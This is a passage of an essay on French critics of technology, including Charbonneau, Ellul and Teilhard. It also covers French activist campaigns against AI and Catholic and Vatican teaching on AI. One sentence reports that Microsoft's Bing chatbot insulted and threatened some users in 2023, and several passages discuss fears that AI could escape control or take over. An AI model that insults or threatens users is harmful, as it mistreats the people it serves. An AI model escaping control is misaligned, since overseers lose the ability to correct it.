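The Covid-19 epidemic tested the last step, from survival to control over all of life. In March 2020 the French government allowed people out of their homes only for listed reasons and made them carry a signed form stating which one applied. Most people complied within days, much as Charbonneau would have predicted. But the restrictions ended, and the last special emergency powers lapsed in the summer of 2022. This suggests that controls can end when an emergency passes, though it is less reassuring about dangers that last for generations, such as nuclear waste.

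Charbonneau could reply that each of these repairs dealt with one harm while growth went on producing others. French transport, for example, emitted more carbon dioxide in 2019 than in 1990, even though engines became more efficient, because people and goods travelled further. His mechanism seems strongest when the harm comes from many small actions, grows with the economy and comes from something with no cheap substitute. It is weak when a government can regulate a few factories and leave everyone else alone. The pressure he described is real, but it leads to total organization only if people never find such a limited way to act, or never undo a control once they have accepted it.

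### Freedom from nature and freedom in it

Eurozine complains that people treat Charbonneau's ideas and Ellul's as interchangeable. Roy reports that Charbonneau never missed a chance to say he put more weight on science than Ellul did. The difference affects what a society would have to limit. The chemists who split the uranium atom in 1938 were trying to understand a puzzling result, not to make anything more efficient, but nobody could have built the bomb without their discovery. In *L'État* Charbonneau blames the nuclear danger on a passion to know combined with a passion to dominate, each for its own sake. A society that stopped worshipping efficiency, as Ellul wished, would still have to deal with the passion to know.

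Ellul and Charbonneau also saw nature differently. Ellul found no harmony in it and called it an immense slaughterhouse, in which a thousand octopus eggs hatch so that one animal can reach adulthood. Charbonneau did not worship nature either, and said ecologists had failed to grasp his main idea, that progress threatens freedom more than it threatens nature. He valued nature because it resists people. A hiker caught by fog in the Pyrenees must judge for himself whether to go on, while a pedestrian in town waits for a light to change. In *The Garden of Babylon*, the English version of *Le Jardin de Babylone*, Charbonneau (1969) thought it significant that people discovered nature in the eighteenth century, just when they were coming to prize individual freedom.

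Charbonneau therefore argued that people need enough power over nature to be free from hunger and cold, but also need to leave enough of it alone to be free in it. These needs are in tension. He thought old farmland had balanced them, with hedges that follow the slopes and no clear line between the farmer's work and nature. He criticized conservationists who cared only about wilderness, because most of Europe is countryside and its future depends on how people farm. His farmland example reflects a visitor's view of the landscape more than the life of the farmer, who was often poor and sometimes subject to a landlord. But he offered it as an example of balance, and denied that any single model could suit every time and place.

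Ellul believed that the way out of a closed world came from God. *Réception et recomposition de l'éthique kierkegaardienne chez Jacques Ellul et Bernard Charbonneau* contrasts Ellul, who wrote separate sociological and theological books, with Charbonneau, who set nature against freedom within each book. Charbonneau wrote that freedom answers a call from beyond nature and culture, but that each person has to answer it alone. He also called man an animal who dreams of freedom and cannot bear it. An unbeliever can accept his account more easily than Ellul's, but it gives little reason to expect that enough people will answer that call.

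### Teilhard and a humanity that becomes one

Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit whom Mounier admired, saw people becoming ever more closely organized and welcomed this as progress towards God, whereas Charbonneau feared it as total organization. Teilhard thought that human minds were forming a thinking layer around the Earth, the "noosphere", and that evolution was drawing it towards a final unity in Christ, which he called the Omega Point.

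*Dos obras de critica en torno a Teilhard de Chardin*, a Spanish Catholic review from the 1960s, summarizes Charbonneau's 1963 book against Teilhard. Charbonneau argues that Teilhard sacrifices actual persons, oneself and one's neighbours, to a universal Person that is really the species. He says that freedom has no place in a process whose result is certain, and that Teilhard reduces evil to a few discords in a general harmony. In his view, the scheme can therefore justify any totalitarian government, and it destroys Christian love, which exists only between persons. The reviewer took this argument for Christian personalism and praised it warmly, apparently unaware that Charbonneau was not a believer.

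Teilhard partly answered this criticism by arguing that true union makes its members more distinct, as good friends bring out each other's characters. But a friend is free to leave, and Teilhard offers little to people who would rather not converge. If history is bound to end in unity, someone who refuses to join can only delay joining. Charbonneau goes too far in saying that this idea justifies tyranny, since a person can expect humanity to unite and still defend everyone who objects. His better point is that Teilhard's theory gives no reason to defend them.

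Later readers have applied the criticism to digital technology. In *Teilhard de Chardin, prophète du cyberespace*, Lafontaine (2002) found Teilhard's spirit in two French books from 2000, by Philippe Quéau and Pierre Lévy, that presented the internet as the completion of human culture and the final route to world peace. Roy calls Teilhard the patron saint of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing with technology, and recommends Charbonneau's book as an antidote. The hope of peace now looks mistaken, since the internet has created many new sources of conflict. But Charbonneau objected to the goal itself, so his objection would be just as strong if the forecast had come true.

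## French campaigns against AI that draw on Ellul and Charbonneau

Charbonneau wanted opponents of industrial society to form local committees with no figurehead, and French opposition to AI looks rather like this. It consists of small collectives, a few associations, and trade unions that joined when AI began to affect their members' work. Only some of these opponents say they draw on Ellul and Charbonneau. The group that acknowledges the debt most openly mainly writes and investigates. The broadest coalition launched its campaign without naming either man.

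### Who reads them

The Grenoble collective Pièces et main d'œuvre has the clearest claim to descend from Ellul and Charbonneau. It became known for opposing nanotechnology. In June 2006 demonstrators in Grenoble protested against the opening of Minatec, a large nanotechnology research centre, and in 2009 and 2010 opponents disrupted a national public debate on nanotechnology. The collective's slogan was that to take part is to accept. The philosopher Renaud Garcia writes in the collective's *Leur nature et la nôtre*, a foreword from July 2024, that the group wants to create "swarms of investigators" who uncover new technologies where they live, in order to thwart them.

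Introducing the third volume of a "green library", a series of portraits of writers who defended nature and freedom together, Garcia explains why Ellul and Charbonneau are missing. He says the collective has already covered them and lists three of its publications about them. One is Bernard-Maugiron's booklet on the two friends, and its foreword ends with "Stop the machines! Read Ellul, read Charbonneau!" Garcia adds that the trouble is "the sacred transferred" onto the two men, not the men themselves. Ellul had said that the sacred was transferred onto technique, so Garcia is using Ellul's own idea to tease his admirers.

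Unlike Ellul, Garcia separates technique from technology, which he defines as the application of science. He counts an axe as technique and gene editing as technology, and he objects to the anthropologist Philippe Descola for treating implants as a continuation of stone tools. Ellul's idea of technique included things that need no modern science, such as a filing system. The collective therefore has a narrower target than Ellul had, and is closer to Charbonneau, who put more of the blame on science.

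The name of Technologos, an association that holds conferences on technique, suggests Ellul, who insisted that *technologie* means discourse about technique. Its meetings range more widely than his work. *Technique, médecine et santé*, the programme of its fourth conference, includes a sociologist's talk on workers as sentinels, whose illnesses give early warning of what industry does to everyone's health. A speaker at its December 2025 meeting on the "megamachine" drew on another tradition, that of *Socialisme ou Barbarie*, a left-wing review of the 1950s and 1960s (Technologos, 2025). Some of its writers thought the main conflict in modern societies was no longer between owners and workers but between people who give orders and people who carry them out, a problem Ellul would have recognised.

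Écran total ("Total Screen") brought together people who were resisting computers at work. Its founders met at Montreuil, near Paris, in October 2013. Écran total's *Rencontre pour vous libérer de l'informatique et de la gestion* (2013), which announced the meeting, promised to free people from computing and management. The founders thought that one obstacle was a lack of links between people who wanted to resist. The network included teachers, social workers, and farmers who refused to put electronic tags on their sheep. The sheep farmers and social workers both had to enter their work in a database so that someone elsewhere could check it. Joining computing to management closely fits Ellul's definition of technique. In Toulouse, Écran total Occitanie (2022) linked data centres, phone masts, wind turbines and a planned lithium mine to one project of "total digitisation", which sounds like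 Charbonneau. These resemblances do not establish influence, because people who fill in forms all day could reach the same conclusions without reading either man.

Anti-Tech Resistance prefers direct action. The group reported in its press release *European Cyber Week* (2024) that it had forced the cancellation of a talk at a security conference in Rennes that November, despite heavy policing. It objected to the claim that AI would strengthen French security and sovereignty, and it called the research institutes and arms companies involved a "technocrat mafia". Charbonneau also attacked technocrats, but so have many others, so the phrase alone does not show where the group got its ideas. A cancelled talk is a definite but small result, since the institutes could continue the work it was about.

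### The Hiatus coalition

The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 gave the critics a common target. On 6 February, a coalition called Hiatus, made up of more than twenty organisations including the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (Human Rights League), published a joint appeal in Le Monde, *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025). Trade unions had joined the civil rights activists, according to *France*, a German news report from heise online.

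La Quadrature du Net, an association that defends rights and freedoms online, published the coalition's founding manifesto in *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025). The coalition first argues that more computing power requires more chips and data centres, which require more mining, water and electricity. It then lists the people affected: badly treated workers in poor countries, employees who lose their skills and are supervised more closely, and people who depend on public services that governments are cutting. It also says that handing important work in health and education to AI may change human beings in ways nobody can yet judge.

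Only that last worry is close to the personalists' main concern. The founders do not mention Ellul or Charbonneau, and their emphasis on race, gender and colonial exploitation comes from other sources. But their complaint that all of society must "adapt" to AI resembles Ellul's attack on talk of the computer "challenge".

The coalition demanded democratic control of AI and "a drastic limitation of its uses". It did not ask for a complete ban, and it accepted that some applications might serve the public. It told politicians who want Europe to keep up with the United States and China that Europe had probably lost the race already. This is a good reason not to spend public money on the race. But if Europe has lost, limits in Europe will have little effect on the most powerful systems, which other countries build.

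In *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*, the internet engineer Bortzmeyer (2025) generally agreed with the coalition's organisations, but thought their appeal was misdirected because it gave AI too large a role. A minister who wants to refuse more benefit claims can do it with a spreadsheet, or with stricter instructions to the clerks. Ellul's theory can answer this objection, because the spreadsheet and the instructions are techniques too. The coalition can use that answer less easily, because it had made its case against AI in particular.

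### The summit and the counter-summit

President Macron used the summit to attract investors. The largest pledges towards his 109 billion euros came from the United Arab Emirates and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm. He offered companies plentiful nuclear electricity, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who feared a catastrophe were disappointed that the Paris summit spent so little time on them. About sixty countries signed a closing declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

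On the afternoon of 10 February, the philosopher Éric Sadin and the journalists' union SNJ held a counter-summit at the Théâtre de la Concorde, a few hundred metres from the summit. The Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices (2025), an alliance of artists' and authors' organisations, listed the event's seven themes as the environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. According to an advance notice in Nouvel Hay (2025), about twenty people would speak, including teachers, translators, dubbing artists and makers of animated films, and the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, would attend.

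Sadin explained his plan beforehand in an article for Green Left. He wanted people to describe what AI had already done to their own work, because he considered engineers and entrepreneurs "both judge and jury". He expected to hear that media groups meant to replace subeditors, and that animation studios were taking only months to wipe out skills that had taken years to learn. He also expected translators to report that publishers now sent them poor machine translations to repair for less money. A publisher can call this work correction and pay a lower rate, but a translator who has to check every sentence against the original may save little time.

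Sadin distinguished three kinds of AI. The first helps engineers, for instance to save fuel in aircraft, and leaves people in charge. The second interprets situations and recommends what to do, which gives it authority over how people work. The third has produced sentences, images and sounds since late 2022. He thought the last two kinds redefined humanity, and he worried that children might no longer bother to learn to write. In an interview with Libération (2025) that October, a critic described another danger. A chatbot can learn from someone's writing which words are likely to move them, and a company can use those words to sell things. This is easier to test than a general decline of language, because researchers can measure whether such messages persuade people.

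The seven themes did not include surveillance or human extinction, and Sadin's article mentions neither. La Quadrature du Net had addressed surveillance separately in a November 2024 video that presented AI as the automation of the police state. Extinction was left out partly because of Sadin's method, since a meeting built on personal experience can hear from a translator who has lost work, but not from anyone who has lived through an event that has not happened. Someone who fears an AI takeover could still use Sadin's argument that people should grasp a development as it germinates, because society always wakes up too late.

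The artists' alliance called for a "humanist alternative" and opposed the plundering of works and workers' growing insecurity. Nineteen organisations signed its statement. Four of them were devoted to translation, including En chair et en os ("In Flesh and Bone"), a collective for human translation. Sadin wanted each profession to draft a charter of minimum demands because he had little faith in legislators.

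The professions disagreed about what to demand. Sadin thought that artists who asked AI companies for payment were accepting the machines that would replace them. The *Appel à mobilisation face à l'IA générative* (2026) from Scam, a French society that collects royalties for authors, called for legislation instead. It urged the National Assembly to quickly schedule a bill protecting human creation and to pass it without amendment, because any change would make the final vote impossible. It argued that respect for intellectual property gives AI a secure legal basis, which is close to what Sadin feared. He was right that a royalty does not give a translator her work back, but it would give her some income, which a charter that publishers are free to ignore might not.

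### Data centres and a quarrel in Marseille

Sixteen undersea cables come ashore at Marseille and connect Europe with Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Data centres are built near them because shorter connections are faster. La Quadrature du Net's *Investigation* counted twelve in the city. Digital Realty, an American company, had four and was building a fifth. It builds and runs the centres and rents space in them to firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Netflix.

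Marseille residents formed the collective Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("The Cloud Was Beneath Our Feet") in late 2023. It unites La Quadrature du Net with a local group against police technology and the Gammares, who teach people about the city's water. Its members mapped the data centres and their cables, and in September 2024 they held a press conference against Digital Realty's fifth data centre, on the site of an old sugar silo. La Quadrature du Net's *Press conference in Marseille against Data Centers* gives their slogan, "Reclaiming control over digital infrastructure!" That November they organised three days of debates and a walk past the data centres, announced in La Quadrature du Net's *Festival* (2024). In February 2025 the collective's *Réponse à l’enquête publique portant sur la demande d’exploitation d’un data center* (2025) answered a public inquiry into a data centre and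 warehouse planned by the property company Segro.

Their published investigation cites neither Ellul nor Charbonneau, but their methods are quite close to those of the two friends, who opposed particular building projects on the Aquitaine coast in the 1970s.

Le Platane and Garcia, who do follow that tradition, attacked the collective and La Quadrature du Net for it in *Marseille, tête de réseau global (6)*. They grant that the investigation contains useful facts, but call the two groups "false criticism". They cite a passage in which La Quadrature du Net describes the digital world it wants, with alternative servers and decentralised networks that help people share knowledge and escape surveillance. "That world is not ours," they reply. They argue that opponents who worry mainly about cameras and facial recognition have missed the larger project of steering a whole city, from the home upwards.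 They oppose the booking system at the Sugiton cove for the same reason, and would still oppose it if nobody scanned the visitors' codes.

Charbonneau would probably have agreed with the campaigners about the city, since they describe what he meant by total organization. Ellul is less clearly on their side, because La Quadrature du Net's wish closely resembles the hope he briefly placed in small computers in 1982.

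Le Platane and Garcia add that an invitation to their opponents' round tables would be a bad sign, and they promise readers only the clear-sightedness of people who are isolated and defeated. This stance protects them from compromise, but it is a poor way to stop a building from going up, which usually requires residents, lawyers and sympathetic councillors to work together despite disagreeing about much else.

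The Marseille collective counted about fifteen local fights against data centres in France in December 2025. Regnauld reports the figure in his book for La Fabrique, where he welcomes these fights but considers them insufficient. He compares them with the campaign against large farm reservoirs. Protesters can occupy a reservoir because it is in one place, but digital services are spread over many sites. If residents of Marseille defeat a data centre, its owner can build near another city, and the customers may never notice. He adds that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, so the campaigners are often opposing something their neighbours use every day.

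### Why they distrust calls for a pause

Pause IA, the French branch of the international PauseAI network, campaigns against AI for a different reason. It fears that people could lose control of the most powerful AI systems, perhaps with deadly results. It asks governments to agree to halt their training until developers can show that the systems are safe.

Hiatus wants to limit how people use AI, while Pause IA wants to limit what companies build. A law against scoring benefit claimants would meet part of Hiatus's demand but leave an American laboratory free to train a much stronger model. A treaty on training might stop that laboratory, but pupils could still use existing chatbots for their homework. Large data centres are the most obvious common target, because companies need them both to train new models and to run old ones, but blocking a Marseille data centre that stores films would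 do little to prevent an AI takeover.

Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* is an especially blunt rejection of the pause. Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school, wrote it in December 2025. He argues that AI's main dangers would remain even without the stolen data, environmental damage and surveillance that make up much of Hiatus's case. He thinks people who let a machine reason for them will lose the ability to reason, as people who never walk lose their fitness. He expects people to give up their judgement cheerfully, not lose it in a "coup d'état" by computers. Many drivers already give it up when they follow a satnav without looking at the road signs. No law would have to force people to consult a machine, because an insurer could refuse to cover decisions made without one.

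Mulet-Marquis calls petitions for a moratorium a "diversion" and asks how a delay of one, five or ten years would solve any of AI's problems. This is a fair question about the problem he describes, since pupils could become dependent just as easily after a pause. But if the problem is that engineers don't yet know how to keep a powerful system under control, they could use the delay to find out.

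He is harsher about people who warn that AI might replace or exterminate humanity. He considers this an old technique of "manipulation by fear", which makes everything else about AI look harmless or even desirable. The suspicion is reasonable when the warning comes from someone selling AI, but it fits Pause IA badly, because its members want to stop companies from building AI. A writer in La Vie des idées (2025) similarly treated superintelligence as a mythology and found it in the open letter of March 2023, although the letter also raised the summit critics' concern about jobs.

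Regnauld objects on political grounds to people who make a halt or a moratorium their only solution and don't challenge the capitalist order that plans and funds AI. A pause campaigner could answer that a treaty on one dangerous technology is already hard to get, and that having to replace capitalism first would make it harder.

Mulet-Marquis declines to discuss how capable AI is or may become, because he thinks that debate would hand the subject to experts and shut out the public. His argument about dependence holds up without it, since better machines would only make dependence more tempting. But he has no grounds for saying that an AI takeover will not happen, because that depends partly on what the machines can do. Elsewhere in the essay he comes close to fearing one. He expects armed robots on battlefields within five years, mentions talk of letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, and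 predicts that people will become useless to the great machine and slow it down.

He also makes an argument about viruses that Pause IA could borrow. Some biologists make dangerous viruses more contagious to study them, and he warns that a single laboratory accident could cause a global disaster. He denies that this is an unrealistic scenario meant to frighten people, and he proposes stopping such research, "at least for a time".

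## Catholic ecology in France after Laudato si'

French Catholics were also reading Ellul and Bernanos in these years, encouraged by the encyclical *Laudato si'* (Pope Francis, 2015), although it mentions neither writer. The encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church, concerns the care of the Earth and treats technology as a moral problem in its own right. In autumn 2015, a group of young Catholics launched a magazine to promote the encyclical's main idea. Ten years later, a much older Catholic institution devoted its annual meeting, held in Bordeaux, to AI, and its president opened with a tribute to Ellul.

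### The technocratic paradigm

Francis begins his chapter on technology by giving thanks for modern medicine and engineering. He asks who can deny the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper, a beauty Duhamel had denied. But Francis worries about power, because nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing give the people who have the knowledge, and especially the money, an "impressive dominance" over everyone else.

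Francis sees behind this power a habit of mind that he calls the technocratic paradigm. A person with this habit treats a thing as if it had no form of its own and applies rational procedures to get everything possible out of it. A forester, for example, calculates the yearly timber yield of a mixed wood and replaces the wood with rows of a single fast-growing pine. Francis idealizes the past when he thinks people once worked with what nature allowed. Ancient farmers and shipbuilders stripped hillsides around the Mediterranean, though they could not do it on a modern scale. His main complaint is that the habit has spread from science and engineering to the economy, politics and the treatment of human beings.

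Most of this comes from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and theologian. Francis cites his book *The End of the Modern World* eight times, six of them in the chapter on technology. Guardini thought that modern people had never learned to use power well, and that technology advances for the sake of power, "a lordship over all", and not for profit or human welfare. His book came out in 1950, at about the time Ellul finished his own on technique. Ellul thought that technique advances without any aim, while Guardini saw a motive behind it, which brings him closer to Charbonneau's idea of a "passion to dominate". Guardini's claim is plausible for governments that build bombs, but much less so for a nurse who sets up an infusion pump.

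Francis cites none of the four French critics, but he does cite Teilhard, whom Charbonneau attacked, and the philosopher Paul Ricœur, who wrote for *Esprit*. French thought of the 1930s also influenced the encyclical indirectly. The social ethicist Walter Lesch, in *Französische Kontroversen zur Programmatik einer ganzheitlichen Ökologie*, traces the Church's use of the word "integral" to *Humanisme intégral* (1936) by Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who had helped Mounier launch *Esprit*. The encyclical therefore shares some intellectual sources with the personalists, but this does not show that the pope had read Bernanos or Ellul.

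Francis argues that technology is not neutral, because its products create a framework that shapes how people live, often to suit "certain powerful groups". Suppose a town builds a ring road. Shops move out to it, the grocer in the centre closes, and a widow without a car can no longer buy her own food, even though no driver has misused a car. The council thought it was deciding about traffic, but it was also deciding what kind of town this would be. Mounier had also called technical progress "never neutral", but he meant that it leads to a good end.

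Francis then says two things that are hard to reconcile. He calls it "inconceivable" today to use technology as a mere instrument, because its internal logic dominates whoever uses it. Four paragraphs later he writes that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology". He probably means that people can do a good deal by changing their culture together, though one person alone can do little. His example is a cooperative of small producers that adopts cleaner methods. Francis is more hopeful than Ellul, but he offers little argument for his view beyond the existence of such cooperatives.

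Francis comes close to Charbonneau when he warns that looking only for a technical remedy to each environmental problem hides deeper problems. But he also repeats Benedict XVI's call for a "true world political authority", partly to protect the environment. Charbonneau expected ecological damage to produce something like a world state, which he dreaded. The Australian theologian Robert Gascoigne, in *Pope Francis’ Critique of the ‘Technocratic Paradigm’*, notes that Francis returned to the paradigm in a second letter, *Laudate Deum*, in 2023.

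### *Limite*, 2015 to 2022

Francis proposes integral ecology, which treats care for nature, for the poor and for human life as one question. He writes that people who fail to see the worth of a poor person, an embryo or someone with a disability will find it hard to hear the cry of nature, and that protecting nature is incompatible with justifying abortion. Readers in most countries noticed what he said about the climate and the poor, but in France the idea of integral ecology appeared during a dispute about the family.

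As Lesch describes, France legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, and a movement called La Manif pour tous ("Protest for Everyone") brought hundreds of thousands of opponents into the streets. Three of its activists, Gaultier Bès, Marianne Durano and Axel Rokvam, published the manifesto *Nos limites* in 2014, subtitled "for an integral ecology". They used the phrase before Francis made it famous, and a French journalist had used it by 2007. *Limite* followed in September 2015, edited by Paul Piccarreta. It appeared about four times a year, in issues of about a hundred pages.

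In an article about the magazine *Limite*, the philosopher Fabrice Flipo (2019) found much in the manifesto that sounded left-wing. The book attacked consumerism, praised schemes that sell farmers' produce directly to households, and supported the people occupying the site of a planned airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes. Bès lived without a refrigerator. But the book's main theme was the need for roots in family, religion and nation, and Flipo thought the magazine, too, dealt less with ecology than with the market.

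The manifesto cites Bernanos as one of several conservative authorities. The magazine often presented Ellul, Charbonneau and the English Catholic writer G. K. Chesterton as guides to a third way between capitalism and state socialism. One special issue took its title, "We are revolutionaries in spite of ourselves", from the 1935 Directives. Flipo objects that the manifesto draws on Ellul and Charbonneau selectively. It keeps mainly Charbonneau's assumption that a couple is a man and a woman, which hardly anyone disputed in his day. It omits that Ellul, whatever his private religious views, defended a medical centre where women could have abortions and supported assisted reproduction.

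In April 2017 the editors put a robot on the cover with the headline "The Great Replacement (the real one!)". They were mocking the far-right conspiracy theory that immigrants are replacing the French, and drawing attention to machines that replace workers. Bernanos had a different fear, that workers would keep their jobs and stop thinking.

The magazine's name refers to its argument that people who accept limits on what they do to a river should also accept limits on what they do to the human body. The argument has some force against techniques such as embryo screening. A laboratory that discards embryos with a defect treats human life as material to sort, and a critic of the technocratic paradigm can consistently object to that. The argument has much less force against same-sex marriage, which is a legal status and requires no machine. The limits also differ in kind. Overfishing destroys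 a fishery whatever anyone believes, but people disagree about who may marry because they hold different moral views. Ellul's case suggests that someone can accept the whole criticism of technique and still reach liberal conclusions about medicine.

Piccarreta wanted the magazine to carry social and ecological ideas to conservatives. Two of his contributors came from a socialist review, and one of them was Muslim. Another writer defended the policies of Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, in issue nine, and the founding contributor Jacques de Guillebon left for a far-right monthly, *L'Incorrect*. Piccarreta told Flipo that he felt he belonged to the left but had been blacklisted there because of his own early association with *L'Incorrect*.

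The journalist Eugénie Bastié, who was moving further to the right, left the editorial team in October 2019. Lesch thinks her departure cleared the air, but it did not settle what the magazine was for. Piccarreta closed it in October 2022, after 27 issues, explaining that a magazine critical of capitalism did not want others to treat it as part of a reactionary attack on modernity. Lesch blames naivety about allies. He adds that the moderate contributors had consistently refused xenophobia, which made the magazine incompatible with the Rassemblement national, the main party of the far right. (Whether the whole tradition leans that way is a larger dispute.)

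### The Semaines sociales in Bordeaux

The Semaines sociales de France, an association that has organised meetings on Catholic social teaching since 1904, devoted its 99th session to AI on 15 and 16 November 2025. It published the proceedings as *La révolution de l’IA, un défi éthique et démocratique* (2026). Its president, Isabelle de Gaulmyn, placed the session under the patronage of Pope Leo XIV, Ellul and a boy with Down's syndrome whom she called Jimmy. The Pope had sent a message asking participants to approach AI with responsibility instead of fear, and warning them against handing decisions about people's lives to algorithms. Jimmy's father had told de Gaulmyn that AI was helping his son to do more by himself.

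De Gaulmyn summed up Ellul as teaching that technique matters less in itself than for the place it occupies in people's minds. This is fair to his theology, in which people make technique sacred, but it omits his claim that nobody steers technique, which would have challenged the premise of a meeting about how to steer it. Jimmy's case is still a serious answer to Ellul, because a machine has made him freer and a society that cared only about efficiency would do little for him. It would be hard to say to Jimmy's father, but Ellul could reply that nobody can have the machine's help without its other effects.

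The philosopher Olivier Abel used Ellul more precisely, citing his book on modern commonplaces, which continued the exercise the Bordeaux friends had practised in their press club. Abel worried that AI accumulates data, including errors and clichés, and predicts what is probable without regard to why anything happens. A chatbot trained on text that repeats a phrase ten thousand times will reproduce it fluently, which will make the phrase sound truer. He also feared that a few companies would monopolise knowledge, and that AI changes things faster than people can make rules for it. Neither he nor the speakers at the opening mentioned Bernanos or Mounier.

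Bernanos's argument about fingerprints nevertheless came up, though nobody named him. Bernard Cazeneuve, interior minister during the 2015 terrorist attacks, defended the use of AI in intelligence work but warned that an authoritarian state could turn a central file of faces against basic freedoms. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist, said that citizens now need protection from the state as well as by it. Arnaud Danjean, a former intelligence officer, answered that better algorithms let the services look at fewer people. He may be right about a service that wants to do so, but Bernanos was worried about how a later government might use the records.

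Other speakers in the Semaines sociales de France proceedings raised disinformation, lost jobs, the theft of authors' work and data centres' energy use. A volunteer from Emmaüs Connect, a charity that helps people get online, estimated that about 30 per cent of the population struggle with digital services and that 10 per cent are shut out entirely. As public offices move their procedures online, these people lose benefits they are entitled to. This is an example of technology that is not neutral, since a website can exclude people even when it works as its designers intended.

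Mathieu Guillermin, a physicist and philosopher at the Catholic University of Lyon, told the audience that some people expect AI to become more intelligent than humans and escape their control, perhaps with apocalyptic results. When asked about this afterwards, he called general AI and superintelligence humbug, at least while computers remain what they are. He argued that a computer differs from a thermostat only in complexity. In his view, a machine trained to reproduce people's examples cannot produce anything radically new, and real intelligence requires being alive.

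Guillermin allowed one exception, for tasks where a program can calculate a score, as in the game of Go. There it can try things nobody has shown it and find moves that no human had seen. This exception turned out to be large, because a computer can check a mathematical proof much as it scores a game. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had no human proof to copy. Guillermin's point about life may still be true, but it doesn't bear on whether people can control AI, since a Go program is not alive and still beats people who are trying to stop it from winning.

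Guillermin was more convincing about what AI cannot replace. He argued that a chatbot can make a better picture in seconds than a child makes in three days, but nobody wants the chatbot's picture, and that words of sympathy have value because someone feels the sympathy. This argument is close to Mounier's idea of the person, and it would hold however capable the machines became. Guillermin also attacked the "tyranny of lateness", the constant warning that anyone who does not adopt AI at once will fail. Ellul had said much the same about the computer "challenge".

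Jean Pouly, who runs workshops for parents and children, came closest to Bernanos. He said that machines cannot become human but that people are certainly becoming machine-like. He compared AI to a calculator, which extends the abilities of an advanced mathematics student but may stop a child of seven from learning to count. Pouly thought general AI might arrive between 2030 and 2050, though he wasn't sure. He and Cazeneuve warned that people could become slaves of the machine, but they mostly meant dependence, and neither described a system that resists being switched off.

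Many of the 25 workshops were about using AI well. An engineer showed how drone images let a farmer spray only the patches where poisonous weeds grow. A teacher in Alsace described how seven six-year-olds who had trouble speaking wrote a storybook with ChatGPT, arguing over its suggestions and rejecting some. These are real benefits, and the teacher kept the children in charge, but Charbonneau would have noticed that the farmer now needs a drone, a computer model and a map.

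### The size of the revival

*Limite* printed about 3,000 copies of each issue. Lesch points out that *Philosophie Magazine*, which is not light reading, sells more than ten times as many every month. Flipo reports that a different group of Christian ecologists distributed 30,000 copies of a publication on celebrating Christmas with less consumption. A member of that group told him that *Limite* had little presence in environmental campaigns. Flipo concluded that the magazine was better known than its political influence justified. Newspapers covered both its launch and its closure, partly because young Catholics who quoted Marx and opposed same-sex marriage made an unusual story.

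Ellul has done better than *Limite*. Since 2014, publishers have issued the Directives, an introduction to his work, and a very large anthology, so they evidently expect at least a few buyers. His readers are also more varied than the magazine's. In an interview with Ranc, Patrick Chastenet placed them anywhere from the Greens to the conservatives of *Limite*. He said people were returning to Ellul and Bernanos because they know, deep down, that a new car or a new iPhone will not make them happier. He may well be right, although people have known this for a long time and most still buy new phones.

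## Human dignity in Catholic teaching on AI

The speakers in Bordeaux could draw on more than five years of Vatican statements about AI, beginning with an agreement between the Church and some of the companies that build it.

### From the Rome Call to the G7

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with medical ethics, published the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization also signed it. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security together with privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and the network equipment maker Cisco signed in 2024.

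Nobody enforces these principles, and a company can sign them without changing its plans. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot with its search engine Bing that insulted and threatened some users, which is hard to reconcile with reliability. IBM did give up general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, but its chief executive explained the decision in a letter to Congress about racism and policing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, whose slogan was that to take part is to accept, would presumably say that the companies used the Church's good name without giving anything in return. The Vatican could answer that it has no power over Microsoft and can only try to persuade it.

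In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI. Later that month, in a message on communications, he wrote that the word "intelligence" can mislead people when applied to machines. On 14 June he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He said there that a machine chooses among possibilities using fixed criteria or statistics, whereas human beings can also decide.

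Francis gave the example of a judge who consults a program about whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The program uses the prisoner's record and circumstances to estimate the risk of a new offence. Francis objected that people can change and act unexpectedly. A statistician could reply that judges also make forecasts, sometimes prejudiced ones, and that a program may be wrong less often. That is a good reason to show the judge the estimate, but it doesn't determine who should be accountable to the prisoner for the decision.

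### The argument of *Antiqua et Nova*

In January 2025 the Vatican published a much fuller statement, *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new"), a 117-paragraph note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Alexander Filipović, in an article also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. The American Catholic magazine Commonweal points out that much of the note is a reflection on human nature, although news coverage concentrated on its calls for regulation.

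The argument begins with two meanings of "intelligence". Engineers usually call a program intelligent if it performs some task well. In Alan Turing's test, for instance, a machine passes if a person can't tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican holds that human intelligence is a faculty of the whole person, and that a test of performance measures only part of it.

The note draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works through a question step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. A pupil may check every line of a geometry proof and only afterwards see why the theorem has to be true. Aquinas thought that both belong to a single intelligence. The Vatican adds that this intelligence is embodied, because people know the world through their senses and bodily lives. They can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or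 a sunset. Human intelligence is also relational, since people learn with and from each other, and it seeks truth for its own sake as well as for use.

AI, by contrast, carries out tasks by computing over data. The Vatican grants that AI systems produce texts and images with a speed and skill that often match or surpass those of humans, and that they find solutions their programmers did not foresee. But it says that these systems imitate the products of thought and denies that they think.

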